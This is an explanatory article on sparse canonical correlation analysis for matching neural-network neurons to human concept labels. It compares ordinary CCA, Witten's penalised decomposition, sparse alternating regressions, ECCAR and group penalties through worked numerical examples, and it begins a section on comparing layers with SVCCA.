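# Sparse canonical correlation analysis for matching neurons to human-labelled concepts

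## Neurons, concept labels and canonical correlation

Sparse canonical correlation analysis (sparse CCA) is a statistical method that links two sets of measurements by finding a few variables in one set that vary together with a few in the other. Much of its use has been in biology, on genes and brain scans. Researchers can also apply it to artificial neural networks, which consist of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. People can label the same inputs with concepts, such as "dog" or "grass" for pictures. The task is to match neurons to these concepts.

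Correlating each neuron with each concept separately misses combinations, because two neurons together may correlate well with a concept even when neither does alone. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018), in *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack*, describe ordinary correlation as a tool for one-to-one relations, multiple regression for many-to-one relations, and CCA for many-to-many relations. A probe, a simple model trained to predict a label from activations, usually works like multiple regression in that it relates many neurons to one concept, while CCA analyses all the neurons and concepts together.

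### Two tables with the same rows

The activation matrix X has n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per neuron. The concept matrix Y has the same n rows and q columns, one per human label. Each entry of Y records whether, or how strongly, the label applies to that input. Only the shared rows connect the two matrices. Here is an invented example with six pictures, three neurons and two concepts.

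| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sunny lawn | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on a sofa | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on a beach | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Football pitch | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cow in a meadow at dusk | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Car parked at night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 3 has a correlation of 0.96 with the grass label, and neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.80 with the dog label. Neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.55 with the dog label, but its values look more like a measure of brightness, high on the beach and zero at dusk and at night. Brightness also raises neuron 1's values, and neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.92 with each other.

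This overlap is useful because subtracting three quarters of neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's raises the correlation with the dog label from 0.80 to 0.94. The difference is 2.75, 2.25 and 2.25 on the dog pictures, and 0.75, 1 and 0 on the others. CCA finds such combinations automatically, for both the neurons and the labels.

### What CCA maximises

The method comes from Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, who had in mind problems such as comparing a battery of mental tests with physical measurements on the same people. CCA gives every neuron a weight and every concept a weight. The vector u holds the p neuron weights and the vector v holds the q concept weights. The method chooses them to

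maximise u'Σ_XY v, subject to u'Σ_X u = 1 and v'Σ_Y v = 1.

Σ_XY is the p × q table of covariances between each neuron and each concept. Σ_X is the p × p table of covariances among the neurons, with their variances on the diagonal, and Σ_Y is the matching q × q table for the concepts. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row. An analyst estimates all three tables from the data, for example Σ_X as X'X/n after subtracting each column's mean from X.

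The weighted sums Xu and Yv, which Hotelling called canonical variates, each contain one number per input. The two constraints fix the variance of each variate at 1, so their covariance, u'Σ_XY v, is also their correlation, called the canonical correlation. Without these constraints, the problem would have no solution, because doubling every weight would raise the covariance without changing the correlation.

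After finding the first pair of weight vectors, CCA finds a second by solving the same problem with the added condition that the new variates be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It can continue until it has as many pairs as the smaller table has columns, so with 20 labels there are at most 20 pairs, however many neurons the layer has. Wang and colleagues point out that swapping the two tables changes neither the variates nor the correlations, whereas in a regression it matters which side is the outcome.

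The solution shows where the difficulties of reading it come from. Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, derive it with Lagrange multipliers and arrive at

u = Σ_X⁻¹ Σ_XY v / ρ,

where ρ is the canonical correlation. If Σ_X⁻¹ were absent, each neuron's weight would depend only on its own covariances with the concepts. The inverse makes each weight depend on all the other neurons as well.

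Canonical correlations also stay the same when someone linearly recombines the variables within either set, as when shoulder height and total height replace shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown. Hotelling wanted this property, but it is awkward for matching neurons to concepts. Replacing the p neurons with p linearly independent combinations of them leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, so ordinary CCA gives no special standing to the neuron basis, the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron. A high canonical correlation is evidence that the layer as a whole contains a linear combination related to the labels, but it is not by itself evidence about any particular neuron.

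Concept labels can violate two assumptions of canonical correlation analysis. Hotelling assumed that no variable in a set is an exact linear function of the others. If annotators give every picture exactly one label from a fixed list, the label columns always add up to 1, and Σ_Y has no inverse until the analyst drops a column. Uurtio and colleagues also assume that the data come from a joint normal distribution, which yes-or-no labels do not. The maximisation still makes sense because it needs only covariances, but significance tests derived for normal data may not be valid for these labels.

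### Weights and loadings

For the six pictures, the first canonical correlation is 0.995. This is very weak evidence because there are so few rows, but the coefficients are instructive. The table gives them for columns rescaled to unit variance, so their sizes are comparable.

| Variable | Weight, first pair | Loading, first pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.08 | 0.83 |
| Neuron 2 | −1.33 | 0.57 |
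| Neuron 3 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Dog | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Grass | 0.09 | −0.25 |

A variable's weight is its coefficient in the sum, and its loading is its correlation with the resulting variate. The variate here is roughly a dog detector. Neuron 2 has a positive loading because it tends to be high when the variate is high. Its weight is negative because subtracting it removes the effect of brightness from neuron 1. On its own, neuron 2 rises slightly when dogs are present, though someone reading only the weights might conclude that it signals their absence.

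Papers use these terms differently, which makes them hard to compare. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, define weights and loadings as above but call the variates "scores". Uurtio and colleagues call loadings "structure correlations". Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, write of variables with "nonzero loadings" when they mean non-zero weights. From here on, "weights" means the coefficients u and v, and "loadings" means correlations with a variate.

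### Why the ordinary solution is hard to read

Every entry in the weight column above is nonzero, which is normal for CCA even when the underlying relations are simple. Uurtio and colleagues generated 60 observations in which each of three variables in one set was a copy of a single variable in the other, up to sign, with a little noise added. Ideally, the weights would show three one-to-one matches. In the first pair of directions, the relevant variable had a weight of −0.99, and the rest had weights of 0.18 or less in size. In the second pair, the four weights were −0.41, 0.09, −0.41 and −0.83. The largest still belonged to the right variable, but two unrelated ones had about half its weight. The three canonical correlations were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92, and CCA can easily blend relations when their correlations are this close.

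With four variables, a patient reader can work this out. But a layer may have thousands of neurons, so each direction is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which can obviously be ignored.

Correlated neurons make the weights harder to interpret, as neurons 1 and 2 did above. The same effect appears in Hotelling's first worked example, which used test scores from 140 seventh-grade children. Reading speed and reading power (the names of the tests) correlated at 0.63. In the direction that best matched arithmetic, scaled to unit variance, reading speed has a weight of 1.26 and reading power has a weight of −1.03, but their loadings are only 0.61 and −0.23. On the arithmetic side, the power test has a weight of −0.45 but a loading of about 0.02, so it is almost uncorrelated with the variate it helps to form. The method found a contrast, speed relative to power, that raised the correlation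 between the two subjects to 0.39, compared with 0.24 for the best single pair of tests. The contrast may well be real, but it is hard to see in a list of weights unless one already knows how the tests correlate with each other.

This also happens in newer and larger examples. In *Understanding the Relationship between Cotton Fiber Properties and Non-Cellulosic Cell Wall Polysaccharides*, one of eleven cell-wall measurements has a weight of −0.72 but a loading of 0.64 on the same variate. *Model Building with Multiple Dependent Variables and Constraints* (2011) says that CCA has found few users partly because such weights are "often intuitively unacceptable" in sign or size.

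Some researchers interpret the loadings instead of the weights. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* recommends this on the grounds that small changes in the inputs can change the weights a lot, while loadings are more stable. The evidence on stability is mixed, since in simulations by Helmer and colleagues, CCA loadings needed about as many samples as weights did. A neuron can also have a high loading merely because it correlates with neurons that have large weights. Every neuron has some loading, so loadings help interpret a list of neurons but do not determine which neurons belong on it.

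### A price on weights

Sparse CCA produces the list by adding an l1 penalty to the objective. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute neuron weights, |u₁| + |u₂| + … + |u_p|, and there is usually a similar one for the concepts. *A penalized matrix decomposition, with applications to sparse principal components* (Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie, 2009) limits the sum instead, which has much the same effect.

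The absolute value matters because the penalty grows at the same rate for small weights as for large ones. A penalty on squared weights adds only 0.0001 for a weight of 0.01, so removing that weight gains almost nothing, and the solution keeps thousands of small entries. An l1 penalty adds 0.01 for the same weight. If a neuron would improve the objective by less than the l1 penalty it adds, its weight is set to exactly zero. A stronger penalty therefore leaves fewer neurons. The algorithms that solve this problem differ in important ways, particularly in how they treat correlations among the neurons.

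A weight vector is sparse if few of its entries are non-zero, and its support is the set of variables with non-zero weights. Sparse CCA can then output a pair of supports, such as four neurons and two concepts, together with their weights. For the six pictures, an extreme version that allows only one neuron and one concept per pair would match neuron 3 with grass and then neuron 1 with dog, giving two short statements instead of ten weights.

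*Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* used sparse canonical correlation analysis, with l1 limits on both sides, to match component scores summarising the activity of nerve fibres entering the cerebellum to variables describing an animal's behaviour. In each of the four pairs, the coefficient on the neural side was 1 or −1, which under the usual scaling means that only one neural component remained. The matched units were components of activity, not individual cells, so the study is not a direct precedent for matching individual neurons.

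"Sparse" can refer to zeros in different parts of a method. *SCoCCA* (2026), for example, uses CCA to build a dictionary of concepts from paired image and text embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for a picture or a caption. It then applies an l1 penalty when breaking down a new image's embedding into a few of those concepts. This produces a short list of concepts for each image, not a short list of neurons for each concept.

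A short list of neurons is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A person can look at the inputs that most activate each of five neurons, or switch the five off and see how the network's output changes, but nobody can do that by hand for five thousand. Uurtio and colleagues argue more generally that when there are tens of thousands of variables, zero weights leave the analyst only a fraction of them to consider.

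There are two reasons to doubt such a list. The first is that it may change with a new sample of inputs. Helmer and colleagues found that ordinary CCA weights vary greatly between samples when there are few observations relative to variables, and sparse CCA also either keeps or drops each neuron. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a slight change in the data may be enough to put one on the list and drop the other, so the list would look quite different even though the network was the same.

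A short list may also fail to capture a concept that many neurons carry together, as can happen under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons. A strong enough l1 penalty returns a short list even when many neurons carry the concept. Wu and colleagues prove that their version of sparse CCA recovers the right directions when only a small subset of variables contributes to them. They distinguish this from the case where the two datasets share only a few dimensions but each dimension draws on many variables, which their guarantee does not cover. Shortening the list lowers the correlation even in the six-picture example, where all three neurons together correlate with the dog label at 0.995, while neuron 1, the only one left on the shortest list, correlates with it at 0.80.

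## How the l1 penalty selects neurons and concepts

The choice of algorithm affects which neurons stay on a short list and how much correlation is lost. Many analysts use the penalised matrix decomposition of Witten and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues say became popular because it is simple and quick to run. It can also be worked through by hand.

### The objective and its bounds

The method starts from the table of correlations between every neuron and every concept. After centring each column of X and Y and scaling it to unit variance, the analyst can compute this table as X'Y/n. The method then looks for weights that

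maximise u'X'Yv, subject to ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖u‖₁ ≤ c₁ and ‖v‖₁ ≤ c₂.

The l2 norm ‖u‖₂ is the length of u (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and the l1 norm ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The l1 bound makes the weights sparse. The l2 bound replaces Hotelling's constraints on the variance of each variate with a limit on the length of each weight vector. These constraints differ when neurons correlate.

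A vector of length 1 has an l1 norm of 1 if all its weight is on one neuron, and √p if the weight is spread evenly over all p neurons, so useful values of c₁ lie between 1 and √p. With k non-zero weights, the l1 norm is at most √k, which it reaches when the weights are equal in size. A vector that reaches the bound c₁ must therefore have at least c₁² non-zero weights, and can have many more if they are uneven. The bound thus sets a minimum number of neurons selected but only loosely controls the actual number.

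### Soft-thresholding

Maximising over u and v together is hard. With v fixed, however, the objective is linear in u and the best u has a simple formula, so the algorithm updates u and v in turn until they stop changing. For the neuron update, let a = X'Yv/n, which holds each neuron's covariance with the concept variate Yv. The solution is

u = S(a, Δ) / ‖S(a, Δ)‖₂, where S(a, Δ) = sign(a) · max(|a| − Δ, 0).

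The soft-thresholding function S moves every covariance towards zero by Δ, and any covariance smaller than Δ in absolute value becomes exactly zero. Dividing the result by its length then gives u length 1 again. The algorithm uses Δ = 0 if the resulting u satisfies the l1 bound, and otherwise searches for the Δ that makes ‖u‖₁ equal to c₁. The concept update is the same with the two tables swapped.

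Suppose four neurons and two concepts have the correlations below. The last two columns show the first update, starting from v = (1, 0), which puts all the weight on concept 1.

| Neuron | Correlation with concept 1 | Correlation with concept 2 | After a threshold of 0.2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

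The thresholded values have a length of 0.5, and dividing by it gives u = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). These weights add up to 1.4, so setting c₁ = 1.4 would have given this threshold. For the concept update, concept 1 has a covariance of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78 with the neuron variate, and concept 2 has a covariance of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 removes concept 2 and gives v = (1, 0). Another round would change nothing, so the algorithm stops and matches neurons 1 and 2 with concept 1.

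The result depends on the starting point. With the same thresholds but starting from v = (0, 1), the algorithm instead stops at neuron 3 and concept 2, although the covariance is only 0.5. Witten and colleagues warn that the method may not find the best solution, and suggest starting from the first right singular vector of the table, which is the v that the method would return without l1 bounds. In this example, that vector is about (0.96, 0.29), and starting from it, the algorithm reaches the better solution in three rounds.

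### Later pairs

To find another pair, the algorithm uses deflation: it subtracts the part of the table that the first pair accounts for and runs again on the remainder. That part is d·uv', where d is the first pair's covariance, 0.78 in the example. In the column for concept 1, the entry for neuron 1 falls from 0.6 to −0.02 and the entry for neuron 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.03. The column for concept 2 stays the same because v gave it no weight. With the same two thresholds, the second pair is neuron 3 and concept 2.

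Fixing the bound at 1.4 instead of fixing the threshold gives a different result. The correlations with concept 2 are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.1. Scaled to a length of 1, they add up to 1.35, which is within the bound, so the algorithm does no thresholding and keeps neurons 1, 3 and 4 for this second pair. With the same bound, it kept only two neurons for the first pair.

Asteris, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple and Provable Algorithm for Sparse Diagonal CCA*, criticise l1 methods for this loose control over the number of non-zero weights. Their alternative fixes the number exactly, but this makes the problem NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Choosing 5 of 1,000 neurons and 2 of 20 concepts allows about 1.6 million billion combinations. Their algorithm instead reduces the table to its few strongest components and draws many random directions within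 them. For each direction it keeps only as many of the largest weights as the analyst asked for, and it returns the best pair it found. They prove a limit on how far this pair can fall short of the best possible one, though the running time grows exponentially with the number of components.

Successive variates in ordinary CCA are uncorrelated, and deflation also loses this useful property. Without l1 bounds, deflation still produces weight vectors at right angles to each other, but Witten and colleagues note that this is no longer true once the bounds apply. Later pairs can also be stronger than earlier ones, so the order in which pairs appear is not a reliable ranking. In *Group sparse canonical correlation analysis for genomic data integration*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2013) matched genetic variants to gene activity in 144 brain tumours. With l1 penalties, their first three pairs had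 correlations of 0.54, 0.69 and 0.57.

Several newer methods try to keep different pairs orthogonal to each other. Senar, van de Wiel and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations*, use a version of soft-thresholding that produces nearly orthogonal components. *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* imposes both sparsity and orthogonality as constraints on the decomposition.

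### Choosing the penalty

Witten and colleagues suggest choosing c₁ and c₂ by cross-validation. The analyst fits the weights on part of the inputs, computes the correlation between the variates on the rest, and picks the bounds with the highest average held-out correlation. They also accept choosing the bounds to get a list of a convenient length, as they did with breast cancer data, where they aimed for about 25 genes per chromosome.

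*Penalized Multivariate Analysis* (Witten, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2024), the manual of the accompanying software, describes a way to choose the penalty by shuffling the data. For each candidate penalty, the software runs sparse CCA on the real data and then on copies (25 by default) in which it has randomly reordered the rows of X, so that activations no longer line up with the right labels. It applies Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + c)/(1 − c)), to each correlation c, which makes the values roughly normally distributed. It then computes how many standard deviations the real value lies above the shuffled average, and recommends the penalty for which this number is largest. The software also uses the shuffled copies to compute a p-value.

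Suppose a strict penalty gives a correlation of 0.78, or 1.05 after the transformation, while the shuffled copies average 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap is 7.4 standard deviations. A looser penalty might raise the correlation to 0.85, or 1.26 transformed, but it also lets the method fit more noise in the shuffled data. If the shuffled average rises to 0.69 with the same standard deviation, the gap is only 5.7, so the procedure selects the stricter penalty despite its lower correlation.

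The software takes the l1 bound as a fraction of √p, and one example in its manual tries fractions from 0.1 to 0.7. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, a fraction of 0.1 selects at least 10 neurons whenever the bound takes effect, and 0.7 selects at least 490. Selecting only four would require a fraction below 0.1. The procedure for choosing the penalty uses only the first pair, so the chosen value may not suit later pairs.

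The procedure used to choose the penalty can change the results considerably. Wu and colleagues applied Witten's method to gene activity and DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) in brain tissue from 46 people, half of whom had a history of alcohol-use disorder. The held-out correlation was 0.26 with cross-validation and 0.48 with shuffling. On brain scans and behaviour scores from an autism study, however, cross-validation gave the lower held-out error. Senar and colleagues describe cross-validation of these penalties as unstable, and their method lets the user browse different levels of sparsity instead of settling on one.

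### The assumption of uncorrelated neurons

The exact CCA solution is u = Σ_X⁻¹Σ_XY v/ρ. Witten's update drops the inverse and adds a threshold. Dropping the inverse amounts to replacing Σ_X and Σ_Y with identity matrices, as if the variables within each set, neurons or concepts, were uncorrelated. Witten and colleagues justify this by noting that treating covariance matrices as diagonal had worked well in other problems with many variables.

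As a result, a neuron's place on the list depends only on its own correlation with the concept variate. Once v gives weight to only one concept, the list contains the neurons that individually correlate best with that concept, even if some of them carry the same information.

In the four-neuron example, the weights 0.8 and 0.6 give a neuron variate with a variance of 1 + 0.96r, where r is the correlation between neurons 1 and 2. If r is 0, the variates correlate at 0.78, almost exactly the highest correlation possible with these two neurons. If r is 0.9, the algorithm returns the same weights because it never uses r, but the correlation is only 0.78/√1.864 = 0.57, below the 0.60 of neuron 1 alone. Adding neuron 2 makes the match worse whenever r is above about 0.72.

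Exact CCA on the two neurons would use r. At r = 0.9, it gives neuron 2 a weight of −0.27 for every 1 on neuron 1 and reaches a correlation of 0.61. Neuron 1 alone already reaches 0.60, so leaving neuron 2 out would be sensible.

The loss in correlation can be larger. In the earlier example with six pictures, subtracting part of neuron 2 from neuron 1 raised the correlation with the dog label from 0.80 to 0.94. Neuron 2 correlates positively with the label, so Witten's method can only give it a positive weight or zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the method adds neuron 2 to neuron 1, and the correlation falls to 0.72. The method cannot find combinations in which one neuron corrects another, which are a main reason to use CCA instead of separate correlations.

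For this reason, the method is arguably closer to partial least squares, a relative of CCA that maximises covariance instead of correlation. *Sparse canonical methods for biological data integration* obtains the partial least squares weights from the singular value decomposition of X'Y, and Witten's method computes the same decomposition without l1 bounds.

The assumption is sometimes harmless. In the breast cancer data, Witten and colleagues matched the activity of 19,672 genes to changes in the number of copies of DNA segments, one chromosome at a time. For chromosome 1, the method selected 23 genes, all of them on chromosome 1, although it had no information about where the genes were. Biologists would expect this result, since extra copies of a gene tend to raise its activity. A list of this kind may be good enough for an analyst who wants to know which neurons correlate with a concept,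 but it is much less suited to finding the smallest set of neurons that carries the concept.

### Methods that use the correlations

*Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2009), by Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor, treats the problem as one of making two variates as similar as possible. In the notation used here, it minimises

‖Xu − Ke‖² + μ‖u‖₁ + γ‖ẽ‖₁.

The first term contains u'X'Xu, so it takes correlations among the neurons into account. K is an n × n matrix of similarities between the labels of each pair of inputs, and e has one weight per input. Setting all the weights to zero would trivially minimise this expression. Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor prevent this by fixing the weight of one chosen input at 1 and penalising only the remaining input weights, which they write as ẽ. This makes the problem convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at an inferior solution, as Witten's algorithm can.

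The second l1 penalty applies to inputs, not to concepts. On a network, the method would select a few neurons and a few pictures whose labels those neurons follow. The analyst could compute concept weights as v = Y'e, but no penalty would make them sparse. Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor designed the method for documents in two languages, where it selects a few words in one language and a few documents in the other. It found documents' translations as well as kernel CCA, a version of CCA based on similarities between documents, when there were few word features, and better when there were many.

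Wilms and Croux (2015), in *Sparse canonical correlation analysis from a predictive point of view*, stay closer to Witten's alternating scheme but replace each update with a lasso, a regression with an l1 penalty on its coefficients. Their method fixes the concept weights and predicts Yv from all the neurons together, then fixes the neuron weights and predicts Xu from the concepts. Other papers call this method SAR, for sparse alternating regressions.

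In the four-neuron example, a lasso with a penalty of 0.2 gives neurons 1 and 2 coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3 if the neurons are uncorrelated, the same as soft-thresholding. But if neurons 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9, the coefficients become 0.4 and 0. After neuron 1's contribution is subtracted from the concept, neuron 2's covariance with the remainder is only 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.14, which is less than the penalty. Neuron 1 alone has a correlation of 0.60 with the concept, compared with 0.57 for the soft-thresholded combination of both neurons.

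SAR still alternates between the two sides, and Wu and colleagues say that nobody has proved that such methods approach the true weights as samples grow. The main methods with such proofs come from Gao and co-authors. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the 2017 version first estimates a single matrix that combines the neuron and concept weights of all r pairs. It puts an l1 penalty on the matrix's entries and restricts the matrix to a Fantope, a convex set built from projections onto r dimensions. A regression then refines the estimate, and a final step rescales it. The procedure has to split the data into three parts, which leaves fewer samples for each step. A 2023 version by Gao and Ma avoids the split, but every round requires a singular value decomposition of a matrix with p + q rows and columns. Doubling the number of variables makes this decomposition take about eight times as much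 computation.

### ECCAR

Wu and colleagues designed their own method, ECCAR, to use the full covariances without that cost. It estimates a table B with one entry for each combination of a neuron and a concept, by minimising

½‖XBY'/n − I‖² + ρ Σ|B_ij|.

XBY'/n has one entry for every two inputs, which scores how well the activations on one input match the labels of the other. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term therefore favours a B that matches each input's activations with its own labels and not with those of other inputs. Without the penalty, the best B is Σ_X⁻¹Σ_XYΣ_Y⁻¹, so correlations within both sets count. The algorithm has four steps:

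1. Find the sparse table B that minimises this objective.
2. Estimate the canonical correlations as the r largest singular values of Σ_X^½ B Σ_Y^½.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of B and keep the neuron weights and concept weights of its r strongest components.
4. Rescale both sets of weights so that the variates on each side have unit variance and do not correlate with each other.

The first step also uses soft-thresholding, but applies it to an estimate that already accounts for the covariances. In the four-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 and there are no other correlations within either set. With ρ = 0.2, B has only two non-zero entries, 0.4 for neuron 1 with concept 1 and 0.3 for neuron 3 with concept 2, so each concept gets one neuron. Because the penalty shrinks the entries of B, the second step gives canonical correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, although the variates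 correlate at 0.6 and 0.5. An analyst should therefore compute the correlations from the variates themselves.

Step 4 recombines the r weight vectors, so a neuron with a nonzero weight in only one pair can acquire a weight in another. A neuron whose weight is zero in every pair stays at zero. ECCAR therefore selects one set of neurons for all the pairs together, and the separate list for each pair is less informative.

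Users do not need to fix r before the first step. Wu and colleagues recommend choosing it afterwards by looking for a clear drop in the singular values. They also prove that the method selects the right variables under certain conditions.

Wu and colleagues simulated 400 observations with between 200 and 1,000 variables on each side. Each simulation had two true pairs, with 5, 10 or 15 relevant variables per side and true canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. They measured error by the angle between the true and estimated directions. ECCAR could handle 1,000 variables per side even when the correlations were weak, as long as few variables were relevant. Wu and colleagues report that every other method failed to reach reasonable accuracy at 400 variables or more.

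These conditions suited the method because the true weights were sparse and only 20 variables on each side correlated with one another. Neurons in a layer may correlate much more widely. ECCAR's speed also comes with a weaker theoretical guarantee. Its error bound grows with the number of relevant neurons multiplied by the number of relevant concepts, while the bound on the neuron weights for the 2017 method of Gao and colleagues depends only on the number of relevant neurons.

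ECCAR is much faster than the methods with proofs. With a penalty taken from theory, it was about 100 times faster than the Fantope step alone and about 1,000 times faster than the complete methods. When Wu and colleagues chose its penalty by cross-validation, it was still more than 10 times faster than the complete methods. ECCAR was also faster than Witten's method in the simulations, but slower on the autism data, with 5,995 brain measurements and 14 behaviour scores, where it took 412 seconds against 250, both with cross-validation. SAR took more than three hours, and it was also far slower on text embeddings, though about as accurate.

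In the alcohol study, ECCAR had the lowest held-out squared error, but Witten's method with shuffling had a higher held-out correlation (0.48 versus 0.40).

### A second pair that repeats the first

In these comparisons, Witten's method failed most clearly on data from mouse cells developing into B cells, a type of immune cell. Researchers triggered the process by activating a protein called Ikaros and took 30 samples at five time points, 15 of them from untreated cells. Wu and colleagues matched the activity of 3,869 genes to that of 476 microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. Many of the genes correlated strongly with each other.

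Each method had to estimate two pairs of canonical variates. Witten's method returned two nearly collinear gene variates, with correlations between its variates above 0.90, so the second pair added almost nothing. ECCAR and SAR returned separate directions. ECCAR's second direction appeared to order the treated samples by time. SAR's second direction did not match any known structure, though its first seemed to capture some of the change over time. The Fantope methods had not finished after 12 hours.

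Deflation can cause this when variables correlate. Suppose the analyst in the four-neuron example allows only one neuron and one concept per pair. The first pair is neuron 1 with concept 1. Deflation reduces that pair's entry to zero but leaves neuron 2's correlation of 0.5 with the same concept, since the method treats the two neurons as unrelated. One of the next two pairs is therefore neuron 2 with concept 1. If the two neurons correlate at 0.9, this new pair is mostly a copy of the first. Thousands of correlated genes produce many such copies.

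ECCAR's fourth step makes its variates uncorrelated on the data used to fit them, so it could not have failed in the same way. The order by time is therefore better evidence than the lack of correlation that its second direction was useful. The first pair from Witten's method was also informative. It separated treated from untreated samples, as the other methods' first pairs did, and its 20 largest microRNA weights included four of the five microRNAs known to affect a gene that Ikaros suppresses. ECCAR's first pair gave a much shorter list, which included the fifth of these microRNAs and the gene for Ikaros itself. In this study, correlated variables harmed the second pair most. For neurons, it would be prudent to check the correlations between variates from different pairs before treating the pairs as separate findings.

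### Elastic nets and groups

Methods that use the correlations may instead keep too few variables. Wu and colleagues point out that their method, like the lasso, tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group and drop the rest, even when all of them are relevant. If ten neurons carry nearly the same signal, the list may include only one, with no sign that the other nine carry it too.

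One remedy is an elastic net, which combines the l1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights, called a ridge penalty, that favours sharing weight among similar neurons. The ridge penalty adds a constant to every neuron's variance in Σ_X. In the four-neuron example with a correlation of 0.9, the lasso with a penalty of 0.2 dropped neuron 2. Adding any constant above 0.2 brings it back, and a constant of 1 gives the two neurons coefficients of 0.17 and 0.08. As the constant grows, the ratio between them approaches 4 to 3, the same as in Witten's method. A strong ridge penalty therefore gives nearly the same relative weights as treating the neurons as uncorrelated.

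Some elastic-net versions of CCA ignore the correlations among variables outright. The full calculation is slow when there are very many variables, and *Sparse canonical methods for biological data integration* reports that the method's developers proposed thresholding each variable separately instead. Lin and colleagues also show that, under a particular condition, their algorithms for the l1 penalty and the elastic net reach the same solution. The name of a penalty therefore doesn't show whether a method uses the correlations among neurons.

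The penalties on the two sides can also differ. *Sparse canonical correlation analysis for identifying, connecting and completing gene-expression networks* applied ridge and elastic-net penalties asymmetrically to relate the genes of a known pathway to a large set of candidate genes. An analyst matching neurons to concepts often has a similar imbalance, with thousands of neurons and perhaps 20 labels, and may want to shorten only the list of neurons. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier regression method by Donnat and Tuzhilina for when one table is small. The method is fast and has proven error bounds, but it cannot make both sides sparse.

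Group penalties keep or drop whole sets of variables. ECCAR's version replaces the sum of absolute entries with a sum over groups, where each group contributes the square root of its size times the length of its block of B. The analyst has to define the groups. Lin and colleagues grouped genes by clustering those with correlated activity, which would also work for neurons. They also tested a sparse-group penalty, which drops whole groups and then individual variables within the remaining groups.

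In one simulation, Lin and colleagues used 100 samples, with 400 variables on one side and 500 on the other. Each side had 60 relevant variables in four groups of 20, with 15 relevant and five irrelevant variables per group. The plain l1 penalty missed some relevant variables and selected some irrelevant ones. The group penalty found the right groups but kept the irrelevant variables in them. The sparse-group penalty came closest to the correct selection. In another simulation, errors under the group penalty rose quickly when the relevant variables were spread thinly over many groups.

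The brain tumour data showed a similar pattern. The median held-out correlation was 0.58 for the sparse-group penalty, 0.55 for the l1 penalty and 0.35 for the group penalty. In the first pair, the sparse-group penalty selected 53 and 47 variables on the two sides, compared with 72 and 78 for l1. On a set of 60 cancer cell lines, however, the l1 and sparse-group penalties both had a held-out correlation of 0.98. All three versions used Witten's assumption that the variables are uncorrelated, so these results compare the penalties but not ways of treating correlations.

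Different groupings can also change what an analyst concludes. Wu and colleagues tried two other versions of ECCAR on the autism data, changing only the grouping in the penalty. The first keeps or drops each brain measurement for all behaviour scores at once, and the second groups the measurements by the brain networks they connect. Their median held-out errors were 1.76 and 1.96, compared with 2.19 for the ordinary version, though the ranges across test sets overlapped. The first version gave the largest average weight, by a small margin, to links between the dorsal attention and somatomotor networks. The second pointed to the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory.

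## Comparing layers with dense and sparse CCA

Most research that applies CCA to neural networks compares two activation matrices, X₁ and X₂, rather than an activation matrix and a concept matrix. X₁ and X₂ record how two layers, from the same network or different ones, respond to the same n inputs. Ordinary, or dense, CCA can measure how similar the layers are, but it doesn't identify which neurons are responsible. Adding an l1 penalty produces short lists of neurons and also makes the result depend on the neuron basis.

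### How CCA came to compare layers

Networks are hard to compare because their neurons have no fixed order. Two networks that start from different random weights may learn much the same features, but neuron 5 in one need not correspond to neuron 5 in the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried to pair neurons one to one across networks and found that many had no good match. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used CCA to compare whole layers instead. Other researchers had used CCA to compare models with measured brain activity and to train multilingual word embeddings, but nobody had used it on the layers of deep networks.

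SVCCA, short for singular vector CCA, works as follows:

1. Take the singular value decomposition of each activation matrix, and keep enough of the strongest directions to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run ordinary CCA on the two reduced tables.
3. Average the canonical correlations to get a single similarity score.

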